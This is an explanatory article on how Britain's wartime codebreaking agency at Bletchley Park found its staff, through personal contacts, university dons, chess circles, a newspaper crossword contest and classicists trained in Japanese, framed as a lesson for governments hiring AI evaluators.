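# How Bletchley Park recruited its codebreakers, and what that implies for hiring AI evaluators

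## What was Bletchley Park, and what kind of people did it need?

Bletchley Park is a country house in Buckinghamshire, England. During the Second World War it was the headquarters of the Government Code and Cypher School (GC&CS), Britain's codebreaking agency. The agency's work was signals intelligence, which means intercepting and studying other people's communications. Its best-known staff were cryptanalysts, who work out how to read enciphered messages without the key. They read large numbers of Axis wireless messages, including many that the German armed forces had enciphered on a machine called Enigma. The agency took the name Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) in 1946 and still exists.

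### From Room 40 to GC&CS

Britain had no organisation for reading foreign messages when the First World War began in 1914, but within months it had two. GCHQ's *The birth of Signals Intelligence* describes how they began. The Admiralty, which ran the navy, asked its Director of Naval Education, Sir Alfred Ewing, to lead an attack on German naval signals. He gathered a small team of German speakers, known as Room 40 after the room they worked in. At first they broke no codes, but they sorted and classified the intercepts, which was useful because the pattern of who is signalling to whom reveals a good deal even when nobody can read the words (this is called traffic analysis). Then the Russian navy found copies of a German codebook on the cruiser Magdeburg and sent one to London. After a few days' work, Room 40 had also solved the extra encipherment the Germans applied on top of the code.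 The army's ministry, the War Office, had its own section, MI1(b), which had the first success against German codes, largely because the French shared what they knew.

Staffing such a bureau with German speakers made sense because codes then relied on codebooks, which work like dictionaries. The sender looks up a word and transmits the group of figures or letters printed beside it. Anyone without the book has to reconstruct it by guessing words from context and from a sense of which words tend to follow others.

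By the end of 1916, Alastair Denniston, a former language teacher, was running Room 40. It grew to about 100 staff and produced some 15,000 decrypts, according to Bletchley Park's short biography, *Alastair Denniston*. The team shrank to 15 after the war. In 1919 the Cabinet merged what remained of the two bureaus into GC&CS, with Denniston as its head and about 50 staff. Its public job, Stripp explains in *Bletchley Park*, was to advise government departments on the security of their codes and help supply those codes. A secret clause added the study of foreign powers' cipher methods, which meant reading their encrypted messages.

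GC&CS stayed small for twenty years, mainly because there was little military traffic to read. The National Archives' *Records created or inherited by Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ)* says the agency passed from the Admiralty to the Foreign Office in 1922 because other countries' armed forces were sending nothing worth circulating and most of what it decrypted was diplomatic. Money was short too, and Denniston later called the agency an "adopted child of the Foreign Office with no family rights". It appealed to ministers partly because it cost so little. History Today's *Beyond Bletchley* reports that the Foreign Secretary, Lord Curzon, wrote in 1921 that it was the most accurate and the cheapest means of getting secret political information. The agency still had only about 200 staff when war came in 1939.

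The best account of what the work was like in those years is by John Tiltman, an army officer who arrived in August 1920 on a two-week loan and never went back to his regiment. His *Experiences 1920-1939* describes joining a group of five to seven people working on Russian diplomatic ciphers. Their chief was Ernst Fetterlein, formerly chief cryptanalyst to the Tsar's government, who had walked out of Russia across the Finnish frontier at the Revolution.

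In 1921 the group was stuck on a new Russian system. It gave the cipher clerk several pairs of figures to choose from for each common letter, so the same word could look different each time, and then shuffled the pairs according to a key. Tiltman found a message in which the clerk had enciphered the Russian word for "treaty" seven times with the same choices, which gave him a way to start breaking the system. Fetterlein had already tried, without success, to turn the shuffling keys back into lines of Russian. Tiltman succeeded with English and traced the lines in the British Museum Library to a pocket edition of George Wither, an obscure seventeenth-century poet.

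The talents shown there are patience, an eye for repetition and literary intuition. Tiltman had no training in statistics and recalled having no satisfactory technical books to learn from. When he returned to London in 1930 to start a military section, he found almost no military traffic to work on, so he trained himself and his officers on cipher systems that nobody else could solve or wanted to solve.

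### Enigma, mathematicians and the bombe

Enigma looked like a typewriter with a panel of lamps above the keys. When the operator pressed a letter, current ran through a set of wired wheels, usually three, met a fixed reflector, came back through the wheels by another route and lit a different letter on the panel. That letter went into the message. Pressing the key also turned the first wheel by one place, so pressing the same letter again would normally light a different lamp. A receiver with the same machine in the same settings typed in the cipher text and read off the German. Three wheels with 26 positions each gave 17,576 starting points. The operators could also vary other parts of the set-up, which multiplied that figure enormously, and the Germans changed the settings regularly.

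A gift for languages helped only partly against this kind of cipher. There was no dictionary to rebuild, and the slip that had let Tiltman in, one word coming out identically seven times, could hardly happen on a machine whose wiring shifted at every keystroke. A codebreaker could still guess at the wording of a message, but working out the settings from that guess took mathematical reasoning about wheels, wiring and permutations. *Bletchley Park and Big Science* (Smith, 2021) describes an agency that had long preferred gentleman scholars, usually linguists, historians and classicists, but had begun to take on mathematicians by 1929. By the outbreak of war, its mathematicians included Alan Turing, a logician, and Gordon Welchman, a Cambridge geometer, both of whom were interested in how machines could help with codebreaking.

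Their interest mattered because the agency had more or less given up on Enigma. GC&CS had read an early variant during the Spanish Civil War but had made almost no progress on the versions that the German forces used. Frank Birch, a veteran of First World War codebreaking who wrote the agency's internal history, recorded the pre-war view that Enigma, if it was readable at all, might need "elaborate apparatus which had not yet been designed". In 1939 the British learned that Polish cryptanalysts had for a time succeeded with such apparatus.

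Turing's answer was the bombe, an electromechanical machine whose design Welchman soon improved. A cryptanalyst supplied a crib, a guess at some of the words in a message, usually based on stock phrases from earlier ones. The bombe then ran quickly through the possible settings and ruled out those that could not have turned the guessed words into the letters received. People checked the few that remained. The bombe made an otherwise impossible search manageable, but it did not decipher the messages itself, and its results depended on the quality of the crib.

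Each machine was a cabinet more than six feet high with about ten miles of wire and a million soldered connections. The British Tabulating Machine Company, which made punched-card equipment, delivered the first in May 1940, according to Smith. People inside the agency had argued for a long time over whether such an expensive device would work. Production was slow, with as few as six machines by late summer 1941, and the sections of Bletchley Park competed to use them.

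### The path of one message

When a German army headquarters sent a signal by wireless in the middle of the war, the first person on the British side to deal with it was an intercept operator, who took it down letter by letter. Intercept operators worked for the Y Service rather than GC&CS. The Y Service was a network of listening stations under several ministries, and Smith puts its size at roughly 10,000 people. One of the largest stations, Beaumanor, had 196 radio sets and about 1,300 operators. The operators had to be good at taking down faint signals accurately, but knowing German would have helped them little, since the text was in cipher.

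Teleprinter operators or motorcycle dispatch riders then get the text to Bletchley Park. Army and air force Enigma goes to a section called Hut 6, and naval Enigma to Hut 8. Traffic analysts study the outside of the message: who sent it, to whom, and how busy that link has been. At first the armed services did this work themselves, apart from the cryptanalysts. The National Archives lists the resulting confusion among the causes of failures in the Norwegian campaign of 1940, which ended with the loss of the aircraft carrier HMS Glorious. By December of that year, all the army's traffic analysts were working with GC&CS.

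The cryptanalyst then has to find the day's settings, and needs a crib to do it. Choosing a good crib depends on knowing how similar messages have run before, which the cryptanalyst can look up in the clerks' indexes. The bombe operators, most of them Wrens (members of the Women's Royal Naval Service), then set up the bombe, run it and report where it stops. Once someone has confirmed the settings, an operator can type the cipher text into a cipher machine with those settings to get the German text.

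A translator puts the German into English, which takes judgment. Tiltman had seen how serious a mistranslation could be while working in India in 1925. The Soviet ambassador in Kabul had asked Moscow what joint action it proposed "in view of" the occupation of Waziristan, a border region into which the Government of India had just sent troops. The interpreter translated this as "with a view to" its occupation, as though the Russians and Afghans were planning an invasion. Delhi spent a day in near crisis before somebody questioned the wording.

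Indexers then record the names, units and phrases in the English text, partly on punched cards. The card section alone employed about 300 machine operators and 100 technicians, and some of its machines processed 300 cards a minute. Meanwhile, communications staff, many of them from the Women's Auxiliary Air Force, send the intelligence to the ministry or command that can use it. Room 40 had often failed at this last step. GCHQ's own history suggests that the Battle of Jutland in 1916 might have been a decisive British victory if the admirals at sea had known what Room 40 knew.

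"Codebreaker", then, properly describes one or two of the people in this chain. According to Smith, a bombe running round the clock needed at least ten operators, so the 200 machines that the agency had by 1945 needed more than 2,000, out of a Bletchley Park staff of just under 9,000. The cryptanalysts and translators kept some of the atmosphere of a college common room, while managers openly ran the machine sections like factories. The agency therefore had to hire large numbers of careful, discreet people who could learn a task quickly, and a much smaller number who could solve ciphers that nobody had yet solved.

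### How the civil service normally hired

The ordinary route into government, by competitive examination, was close to useless for recruiting the small group. Victorian reformers had introduced examinations for a good reason, to end patronage, as Willis recounts in the magazine Civil Service World. In 1931 a Treasury minister told the Commons that posts suited to university candidates were "almost entirely filled by open competition" (Hansard, 1931). Nearly 11,000 appointments in 1929 were made by other routes, but more than 6,000 of those went to telephonists, postmen and skilled workmen in the Post Office.

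*Higher Appointments Open to Women in the Civil Service* (1935), a careers pamphlet from the Council of Women Civil Servants, explained how a graduate could apply. The Times printed notices of forthcoming examinations on Thursdays. The examination for the top administrative grade took place about once a year, at the standard of a first or a good second-class degree. Competition was "exceptionally keen". For specialists such as doctors, lawyers and scientists, departments advertised in journals like Nature, and a selection board interviewed qualified applicants. Women had to be single or widowed and normally had to resign if they married.

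The London Gazette's *Regulations Respecting Open Competitive Examinations for Situations in the Junior Grade* (1936) sets out the rules for the administrative grade. Candidates had to be at least 21 and under 24 and, with few exceptions, British subjects by birth. Everyone sat papers in English, essay writing, current affairs and a language, and had an interview worth 300 marks. They also chose optional subjects worth up to 1,000 marks. Mathematicians could choose pure and applied mathematics for 800 of those marks, so the syllabus itself did not exclude the sort of person who might break Enigma.

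Formal recruitment was difficult for GC&CS because its work was secret and unusual. It could hardly advertise codebreaking in The Times when the job existed only in a secret clause. Successful candidates could state a preference between departments, but they could not ask for work they had never heard of. A selection board fitted better in principle, but it relied on a recognised qualification, and codebreaking had none. The formal rules would also have excluded some of the agency's best people. Fetterlein was foreign-born and far too old, and Tiltman, by his own account, had barely passed the army's Russian examination in the year he joined. If war broke out, an annual competition for 22-year-olds would not find experienced scholars quickly.

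GC&CS did at least deal with the Civil Service Commission, which ran the examinations, when hiring its Junior Assistants. The National Archives' *Correspondence with the Foreign Office and the Civil Service Commission* on this hiring covers May 1932 to 1938. The agency was also writing directly to universities years before the war. The National Archives' *Correspondence with universities on Junior Assistant recruitment for GC&CS* runs from April 1932 to February 1939.

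People bring up Bletchley Park today because governments again urgently need a rare skill, this time AI evaluation. This means testing an AI system to find out what it can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards work. A government that wants to judge the most advanced systems for itself needs skilled evaluators, but the companies that build those systems want to hire them too.

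## How did personal contacts supply the first codebreakers?

GC&CS found most of its first wartime codebreakers by asking people it trusted to suggest others. Veterans of Room 40 who had returned to universities looked out for suitable candidates. Alastair Denniston also wrote to contacts at Oxford and Cambridge, describing the sort of person he needed. The agency gave candidates a short course, put the willing ones on an emergency list and called them up when Britain declared war. Some of them then brought in their own friends and students.

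### The spotters and the letters

Room 40 had started in much the same way. Sir Alfred Ewing had been a professor at Cambridge from 1890 to 1903, and when he had to build a codebreaking team in 1914, he turned to his contacts there for bright young men who were good at languages. *'Bright chaps for hush-hush jobs'* (Smith, 2018) dates the agency's connection with Cambridge from then.

By the 1930s some of the Room 40 veterans held senior university posts. Copeland, in *Enigma*, names the ancient historian Frank Adcock and the historian Frank Birch, both of King's College, Cambridge, as the two who did most to find recruits. Churchill College's *Cambridge Alumni* says Adcock's task was to go through the lists of staff and students at both universities. According to Denniston's son, whom Welchman (1997) cites in *The Hut 6 Story*, Birch had gone back to Cambridge after the war but kept in touch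 with Denniston, whose social life consisted largely of sherry parties and golf matches with his colleagues.

Denniston wrote a memoir of the inter-war years in 1944, which his son got published in 1986, according to Coldspur, a website on intelligence history. In it, Denniston explained that he relied on the veterans because they "knew the type required". Adcock, for instance, could compare a student with the people he had worked beside in Room 40, without having to tell anyone, including the student, why he was interested.

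Some of the other contacts probably had no codebreaking past. In 1932 Denniston wrote to C. E. D. Peters at Oxford and asked him to look out for recruits. He took the trouble to explain what Room 40 had been and that nearly all its staff had come from the universities. He wrote again in 1935, when Italy's designs on Abyssinia (now Ethiopia) were straining its relations with Britain. If matters got worse, he said, he might need "trustworthy men with a thorough knowledge of Italian" for translation and intelligence work. A few days later he added that many dons had offered to do this kind of work in the First World War.

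Smith quotes all three letters from the agency's records. The first seems to concern ordinary junior posts. By 1935 Denniston was thinking about a possible war, and he wanted to know in advance who would be available.

The extra work continued after the Abyssinian crisis passed. In January 1937 Denniston told the Treasury that his staff had handled 13,990 cables in the last three months of 1936, up from 10,638 in the same months of 1934. He said they had kept up for the past month only by working overtime. Spartacus Educational's *Alastair Denniston* reproduces the figures. During 1937 and 1938 he discreetly began to build up a reserve.

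### What the recruiters wanted

The criteria come mostly from Denniston's correspondence, which Smith has pieced together. The recruiters wanted graduates of Oxford or Cambridge, preferably with first-class degrees, and cared less about the subject. Denniston wrote that a man with a taste for modern languages would suit and that a mathematical mind was probably best, but that several distinguished classicists were among his ablest people.

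Recruiters ruled out men they thought prone to "nerve weakness". Candidates also had to be young, and in 1937 the agency judged an applicant of 33 "too old". Experience suggested that young men were more likely to break down under the strain, but recruiters thought older men were too rigid to learn the work, which they considered the bigger problem. It also helped a great deal if someone the agency already trusted would vouch for the candidate.

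An outsider could check only the age and the degree among these requirements. The agency relied on the recommender's opinion of a candidate's steadiness and discretion. Denniston also treated the right school and college as evidence that a man was trustworthy, and paid little attention to women or to other universities.

The recommendation reassured the recruit as well as the agency. Peter Calvocoressi, a senior wartime officer at Bletchley Park, recalled recruiters putting veiled questions to friends over a glass of sherry because they could not say exactly what they were looking for. Welchman thought that recruitment through personal contacts was probably inevitable, because nobody could tell recruits what the work was and they needed someone they trusted to assure them that it was worth doing.

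I would not read too much into the age rule.

 

Adcock had held his chair since 1925 when the agency took him back in 1939, and Welchman was 33 when he arrived. The most likely explanation is that the rule applied to permanent staff, who had a whole career to learn the work. In an emergency, Denniston needed people who were already good at something. When the agency sought senior translators of Italian during the war, it set the age range at 25 to 40.

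### A course, a list and a call-up

Denniston did much of the recruiting in person. His colleague Josh Cooper, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Enigma Machine*, recalled that Denniston visited the high tables (where college fellows eat) at Oxford and Cambridge and got several dons to promise to attend a training course. Denniston also arranged for many lecturers to receive what one of them, Gordon Welchman, calls polite notes, asking whether they would serve their country if war came. Welchman, then a mathematics lecturer at Sidney Sussex College, Cambridge, said yes soon after the Munich Agreement of September 1938.

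The agency then called Welchman to London for a week or two of teaching, which he remembered as very informal. The instructors taught the newcomers the established manual methods of making and breaking ciphers and introduced them to the cipher machines then in use. Oliver Strachey, a senior staff member, impressed him with an overview of the problem of getting intelligence from enemy communications. Welchman got the distinct impression that the agency thought it had very little chance against German Enigma. He went back to Cambridge and to the geometry textbook he had been writing for about five years, and learned nothing more of the agency's activities until war broke out.

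Accounts differ on when and where these courses took place. Denniston's memoir dates them to 1937 and 1938, but Churchill College dates Welchman's to March 1939. Smith places them in Oxford and Cambridge colleges, but Welchman and another Cambridge geometer, Dennis Babbage, went to London for theirs. The codebreaker Mavis Batey said Turing attended one of the first at Broadway Buildings, also in London. There was probably a series of courses, at least some of them in London, ending in the spring before the war.

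Denniston wanted the teaching to give the recruits "even a dim idea" of what the agency would require of them. A week or two could not turn anyone into a codebreaker, but the dons who attended learned roughly what they were agreeing to, and the staff had a chance to see what they were like.

The names went on what Denniston called his emergency list of "men of the Professor type". He used the phrase in a letter to the Foreign Office on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war. Turing and Welchman both arrived at Bletchley Park the next day. Copeland writes that about thirty people, many of them from the list, gathered there in the first days of the war.

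Jot101's *Wartime codebreaking* (2014) summarises a 1986 article in the journal Cryptologia in which Ralph Erskine identified many of these recruits. Six had been at King's, among them Turing, Adcock, Birch and the classicist Patrick Wilkinson. The other Cambridge men included Leonard Forster, who lectured in German; Eric Vincent, the professor of Italian; James Passant, a historian; and two mathematicians, Welchman and John Jeffreys. Oxford supplied very few, including T. S. R. Boase, a historian then running the Courtauld Institute of Art in London.

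Nigel de Grey came from outside academia. He was a director of the Medici Society, which reproduced paintings and prints. But he had worked in Room 40 on the Zimmermann Telegram, the German message that helped bring the United States into the First World War, so Denniston knew what he could do.

The list presumably has so many King's men because Adcock and Birch, who were both looking for recruits, began with the people they knew best.

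### The turn to mathematicians

Three of the nine Cambridge men just named were mathematicians. The rest were historians, linguists and a classicist, so in September 1939 Denniston was still recruiting mostly the kind of people he always had. But the recruitment of mathematicians to work on Enigma had begun earlier that year. Peter Twinn, a mathematician, joined in February, according to Copeland, who corresponded with him. Turing's name went on the emergency list in March, the month of Welchman's course. Jeffreys, a research fellow at Downing College, was working at Bletchley by October.

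Cooper gave the courses much of the credit. He said they had brought in humanities scholars like those already on the permanent staff, but also mathematicians of a somewhat different type, who were especially attracted to the Enigma problem. This was partly luck. Daniel Shiu, a former GCHQ mathematician, says in an interview (Birchak 2025, *Daniel Shiu on The Mathematical Legacy of Bletchley Park*) that nobody at the start was sure which skills codebreaking would need next, so Denniston recruited very widely. The Poles had committed to mathematicians much sooner. Their cipher bureau hired three mathematics graduates from Poznań, Marian Rejewski, Jerzy Różycki and Henryk Zygalski, in about 1930, and Rejewski worked out the wiring of the German army's Enigma within a few years.

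According to Welchman (1986), in *From Polish Bomba to British Bombe*, Turing became interested in using machines for codebreaking while at Princeton before the war, and contacted Denniston's agency when he returned to England. *Alan Turing at Bletchley Park in World War II* suggests that he would have met Denniston and his senior codebreakers in London in 1938. Copeland writes that Turing worked on Enigma largely alone for some months before the war and came to London occasionally to talk to Dilly Knox, the agency's Enigma expert. Knox was a classicist, a Room 40 veteran and another King's man. When war came, Turing joined Knox's research section as one of the few recruits who already knew the problem they would work on.

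Welchman started with far less, and a calculation he made that autumn shows what a mathematician could add. German operators at the time began each message by enciphering a three-letter setting twice, which produced six letters. Sometimes the same letter appeared in the first and fourth places, the second and fifth, or the third and sixth. Welchman calculated that this would happen in about one message in eight.

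Only about half of the million or so combinations of wheel order and ring setting (each wheel had an adjustable ring) could produce such a repeat, so each repeat ruled out about half of those remaining. Twelve repeats would halve the million twelve times, leaving about 250 combinations for people to examine. About a hundred messages would normally supply twelve repeats. The plugboard accounted for most of the machine's possible settings but did not affect the test.

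Trying a million combinations from scratch every day would still have been hopeless. Welchman saw that the codebreakers could do the tests once and record the answers as holes in sheets of card. They could then stack the right sheets over a lighted window, and light shining through the whole stack would mark each combination that was still possible.

Welchman hurried to tell Knox, who was furious because Jeffreys was already having such sheets punched. Zygalski had the idea first, but Welchman reached it on his own within about two months of arriving. Before the war was three months old, he had also thought of his improvement to Turing's bombe. He concluded that professionals, however good, may miss what somebody with a different background will see.

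That background would have been hard to specify in advance. Welchman admitted that probability had never been one of his strong points, and his field was a descriptive kind of algebraic geometry, whereas Turing and Rejewski were comfortable with deep problems of analysis. A recruiter who insisted on one branch of mathematics could easily have missed one of them.

### Gordon Welchman's chain

To make the sheets, Jeffreys's team had to run three tests at each of 17,576 wheel positions for each of 60 wheel orders, more than three million in all. Once the sheets were ready, Welchman expected that finding a day's key would take about 780 stackings on average. His own staff that autumn was two young women.

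He therefore drew up a plan for a new section that would run day and night, with separate rooms for registering messages, directing the intercept stations, stacking sheets, breaking keys and decoding. Edward Travis, Denniston's deputy, approved it at once, and the section became Hut 6. To its credit, the agency let a man who had been there for a few months build the section. Bletchley Park counts Denniston's university recruiting and his willingness to let the ablest people lead, whatever their age or seniority, among his greatest contributions.

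Welchman then, in his own words, "quite shamelessly recruited friends and former students". The table lists the best-documented cases, from his book and the Churchill College biographies.

| Recruit | Connection | Arrival | Work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stuart Milner-Barry | Welchman's year at Trinity College | About January 1940 | Hut 6, and its head from March 1944 |
| Hugh Alexander | Friend of Milner-Barry | After Milner-Barry | Hut 6, later naval Enigma |
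| John Herivel | Welchman's student at Sidney Sussex | Late January 1940 | Hut 6 |
| David Rees | Welchman's student at Sidney Sussex | Early in the war | Hut 6 |
| Joan Clarke | Welchman had supervised her in geometry | June 1940 | Hut 8, and its deputy head from 1944 |
| Keith Batey | Mathematics student at Trinity | After his finals in June 1940 | Hut 6 |
| Harold Fletcher | Friend from undergraduate days | August 1941 | Administration of Hut 6 and the bombes |

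Milner-Barry had read classics and was an unhappy stockbroker. Alexander, a King's mathematician, was working for the John Lewis group of department stores. Both were leading chess players. Neither would have appeared on a university list of staff and students in 1939, because they had left more than a decade earlier or gone into business. It took a friend to know that they were clever and might be willing to change jobs.

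Jeffreys had helped Welchman supervise mathematics students for about two years, and together they persuaded some of the best to come to Bletchley, including Herivel, Rees and John Chamberlain. A supervisor sees students tackle unfamiliar problems every week, which is much closer to the work at Bletchley than anything on a degree certificate. Two Sidney Sussex men who were not mathematicians, Howard Smith and Asa Briggs, also joined and did well.

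Welchman also recruited from his old school, Marlborough College. He had kept in touch with A. Robson, his mathematics master there, and asked him for his best young mathematicians. John Manisty was one of those who came. On visits home to Cambridge, Welchman looked for other staff. He recruited June Canney, a doctor's daughter, after an interview in which he asked whether she was colour-blind. She found out why when she saw the charts in Hut 6, which marked the different Enigma keys in coloured pencil. She soon became his secretary.

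Hut 6 had about thirty people by around January 1940. Recruiting them quickly mattered because soon after invading France in May, the Germans stopped enciphering the message setting twice, which immediately made the sheets useless. For months afterwards, Hut 6 depended on German operators' mistakes. Herivel had predicted one of the most useful, a lazy way of setting up the machine that revealed part of the day's key. Churchill College notes that Rees is generally credited with the first break that used it. Both men had been Welchman's students only months before. Welchman later argued that without a trained team already in place, the agency could not have kept going until the bombes arrived.

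Turing also recruited through personal contacts, on a smaller scale. According to Shiu, he called on people he had worked with before, such as the mathematicians Shaun Wylie and Max Newman, who had friends of their own. Churchill College, however, gives the physicist Patrick Blackett an important part in Newman's recruitment in 1942. Newman later founded a section that attacked a different German cipher machine, and Rees and Herivel both eventually moved to it.

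### Where the chain ran out

The chain of recruitment was lopsided. Welchman helped recruit at least a dozen people whom he or Churchill College names, but neither credits any of them except Milner-Barry with a recruit of his own. By comparison, if each of the thirty people who gathered in September 1939 had brought in two others, and each newcomer had brought in two more, four rounds would have raised the total to 930.

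Friends also tend to know the same people, so each new recruit from the same circle added fewer new names. Welchman could easily have suggested Babbage, who belonged with him to a group of Cambridge geometers that met weekly for tea, but recruiters had already approached Babbage before the war. The clusters were noticeable even from outside Bletchley. Jesus College, Cambridge's *Archive of the month* quotes a letter from the senior tutor telling a former student at Bletchley that there was now "quite a collection of Jesus people there".

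Other employers wanted the same people, so in 1941 the government put C. P. Snow, a Cambridge scientist, in charge of allocating scientists and mathematicians. From then on, Welchman had to get his male staff through Snow. He could not tell Snow what Hut 6 did, but Snow had known him before the war, believed him when he said the work was important, and sent him some very good men. Hut 6's share of the country's mathematicians therefore still depended partly on a personal contact, even after the government had ended informal recruitment.

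Recruiting this way was also hard on the recruits, who agreed to the job before they knew what it was. Some of the young men in Hut 6 later wanted to join the fighting, but the agency would not let them go because they knew too much about Enigma and might be captured. One received a letter from his old headmaster calling him a disgrace to his school.

Personal contacts were least adequate for staffing the larger operation around the codebreaking. Hut 6 needed more women than men, for registration, sheet-stacking and decoding. The first women came mainly through acquaintances, but every other section at Bletchley was looking for women too. Travis got the London banks to send some of their brightest young men to deal with the intercept stations. Smith notes that the agency turned to business when academics proved unable to manage people. Eric Jones, who came from a textile firm, took a management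 post and later headed GCHQ.

Turing, Welchman, Milner-Barry and Alexander all came to Bletchley through personal contacts. In October 1941 they wrote directly to Winston Churchill to ask for more staff and equipment, because they needed his help to get enough people.

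## Did skill at chess, crosswords or classics predict skill at codebreaking?

Two of the four men who wrote to Churchill, Alexander and Milner-Barry, had played chess for their country. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *World War II*, the staff joked that GC&CS stood for "Golf Club and Chess Society". Recruiters liked people who were good at puzzles, and some of them became excellent codebreakers. But nobody seems to have checked whether good puzzle-solvers did better than the other clever people the agency hired, so we don't know. The best evidence comes from a Japanese-language course for classicists, because a whole class started together and did similar work afterwards.

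### The chess players

Several strong chess players worked at Bletchley, which helps explain why people concluded that it hired for chess. Three of the five players Britain sent to the 1939 international team tournament in Buenos Aires later worked at Bletchley: Hugh Alexander, Stuart Milner-Barry and Harry Golombek. James Aitken, who won the Scottish championship ten times, joined in 1940.

Milner-Barry, at least, came to Bletchley through his friend Welchman, after the army had turned him down. His great contribution to Hut 6 was finding cribs. He knew German, and he noticed that the same stock phrases and forms of address recurred in the decrypts. By that autumn he was running the section's Crib Room. He admitted he never understood how the bombes worked. Chess may have helped him, but his German and his eye for phrasing explain his success at least as well.

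Accounts of Alexander's arrival conflict. Awesome Stories' *Hugh Alexander* says Milner-Barry recruited him, which fits Welchman's recollection that Milner-Barry arrived first. But in *Conel Hugh O'Donel Alexander*, a memoir of his friend, Milner-Barry recalled that Alexander was already there, having come a week or two earlier. If that is right, somebody else recruited him, perhaps Welchman. Alexander was a trained mathematician as well as a chess player. He had a first in mathematics from King's, Adcock and Birch's college. G. H. Hardy, one of the leading mathematicians of the day, had taught him and called him the only genuine mathematician he knew who had not become a professional one. Alexander started in Hut 6, moved to Hut 8 in 1941 and later ran it.

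It is less clear how the agency found the other two, Golombek and Aitken. Both belonged to the same small circle of tournament players as Alexander and Milner-Barry, so a personal recommendation seems likely. Golombek worked in Hut 8. Aitken spent the war on army and air force Enigma, according to *Codebreakers and Chess* (Wall, 2020). When the Germans fitted the machine with a new reflector in 1944, the agency assigned Aitken to work on it.

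Chess mattered as a way of meeting people. Alexander and Milner-Barry had both been British boys' champion, and they first met when Milner-Barry's sister arranged a tea party. If one player does well and his friends follow him in, the four careers are weaker evidence that chess players make good codebreakers, because they are not four separate tests. The friendship was also useful at work. Huts 6 and 8 competed for time on the bombes, and Milner-Barry thought that he and Alexander settled disputes that would otherwise have gone to their superiors and taken up time.

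Some of the mathematicians also played chess. *Codebreakers at Bletchley* (McGowan, 2005) records that a Bletchley team beat Oxford University 8–4 on 2 December 1944, with Alexander, Golombek and Aitken on the top three boards. The match photograph also shows David Rees among the players. Anyone listing Bletchley's chess players would count Rees as evidence that skill at chess predicted skill at codebreaking, although he had come to Hut 6 because Welchman had taught him mathematics.

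Milner-Barry compared the work to playing a tournament chess game every day for five and a half years. But he rejected the idea that the codebreakers were all mathematicians or chess players, since the two huts grew from about 30 people to several hundred. Tony Comer, a former GCHQ historian, called the belief that everybody at Bletchley was a brilliant chess player "tosh" in an interview in *Profiles in intelligence* (Lomas, 2022).

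### The Daily Telegraph contest

In January 1942 readers wrote to the Daily Telegraph to complain that its crossword was too easy. The chairman of a London club offered £100 to charity if anyone could solve one in 12 minutes, according to Futility Closet's *Audition* (2019), and the editor, Arthur Watson, arranged a contest in the newsroom. Gale's *Cracking the Enigma Code* adds that 25 people took part and that the puzzle was drawn from a hat.

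Five of them finished in time. The first, a Mr Chance of Orpington, took 6 minutes 3.5 seconds, but the organisers disqualified him for misspelling a word. F. H. W. Hawes of Dagenham was the fastest of the remaining four, in just under eight minutes. Stanley Sedgwick was one word short when the bell rang. He was disappointed, because he had finished that day's ordinary puzzle on the train in less than 12 minutes.

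Sedgwick is the entrant whose later career is best known, thanks to Michael Smith (1998), who wrote *Station X*, a history of Bletchley. Several weeks after the contest, Sedgwick received a confidential letter inviting him to see a Colonel Nichols about a matter of national importance. Nichols ran MI8, the military intelligence department that dealt with Bletchley. Sedgwick passed the interview, trained at Bedford and joined the Air Section, where he worked on German weather codes. He knew that the results went into forecasts for Bomber Command. Only after the war did he learn that they had also helped his colleagues break into German naval Enigma. (He ran the dances too, to judge by a comic verse that Bletchley Park has preserved.)

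Michael Smith gives conflicting accounts, in the same article, of whether military intelligence asked for the Telegraph contest or noticed it afterwards. He first writes that somebody asked the Telegraph to organise a competition to find recruits, but then describes military intelligence spotting a source of talent once the letters had started. Oxford University Press' *Clues, code-breaking, and cruciverbalists* reports that the Telegraph held the contest to answer its critics and that the War Office approached successful entrants afterwards.

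The second version fits the details better. Most likely MI8 heard about the contest and then obtained the names, including those of people who had failed. The argument began on the letters page, an outsider put up the money, and the letter to Sedgwick came only weeks later. A department designing its own test would also have been unlikely to pick the puzzle out of a hat. Gale finds it hard to believe that the Telegraph knew nothing. It ran a photograph of the competitors on 12 January and two more articles the next day, in rather grand language, but a newspaper would surely do that with any popular stunt of its own.

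The number of recruits was tiny in any case. Gale says all four successful entrants went to Bletchley, while Futility Closet says only that several did. Those four and Sedgwick would make five people in a staff of 10,000, or one in 2,000. Even if all 25 entrants had joined, they would have been 0.25% of the staff. The historian Chris Smith told the podcast Anglotopia (2026) that the popular picture of dons doing crosswords is accurate for some of the staff but very misleading about the whole. He said there were hundreds of such people, compared with thousands of others, mostly young women, who did machine, communications and clerical work.

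Crosswords resemble one part of the work on Enigma, because the machine could never turn a letter into itself. A codebreaker who guessed that a message contained a certain phrase could write it under the cipher text, slide it along, and rule out any position where a letter fell beneath the same letter. At a wrong position, each letter has roughly a 25 in 26 chance of avoiding such a clash, so a ten-letter guess survives at about two-thirds of wrong positions ((25/26)^10 ≈ 0.68). A twenty-letter guess survives at fewer than half, so long phrases were especially valuable.

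Someone who enjoys fitting words into a grid might well take to codebreaking, but a crossword has clues and a guaranteed answer, and the contest also rewarded speed. A codebreaker could spend weeks on a message without knowing whether anybody could solve it. Sedgwick missed the 12-minute limit and still got the job, so meeting it can't have been a requirement. Recruiters used the contest to find candidates and interviews to choose among them.

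### Classicists learning Japanese

Also in January 1942, John Tiltman was interviewing classicists. Japan had entered the war the month before, and GC&CS was badly short of people who could read Japanese. The School of Oriental and African Studies (SOAS) in London was the only British university institution teaching the language. *Frank Daniels' report on the wartime Japanese courses at SOAS* (Kornicki, 2018) describes how the school had tried and failed before the war with Japan to persuade the government to start training people.

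When GC&CS finally asked for help, SOAS replied that fully training a linguist would take five years. Under pressure, it later agreed to a two-year course, but Tiltman wasn't satisfied. As MK Heritage's *Japanese Code School* explains, he had taught himself enough Japanese in six months to break the codes of Japan's military attachés. He thought good students could also become useful in about the same time.

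Tiltman was advised to look for classics scholars, and approached senior figures at Balliol College, Oxford, and St John's College, Cambridge. Most students of science and modern languages had already gone into war work, but nobody had yet found any for classicists, so he could choose from the best.

The British Academy (2015) gives two reasons why classicists suited intelligence work. Schools steered many of their brightest pupils, mostly boys, towards classics, and classicists were used to working with fragments and unfamiliar terms. An employer would need to know which reason mattered more, because the first would apply to any subject that attracted the brightest pupils, and only the second is a reason to prefer classics itself.

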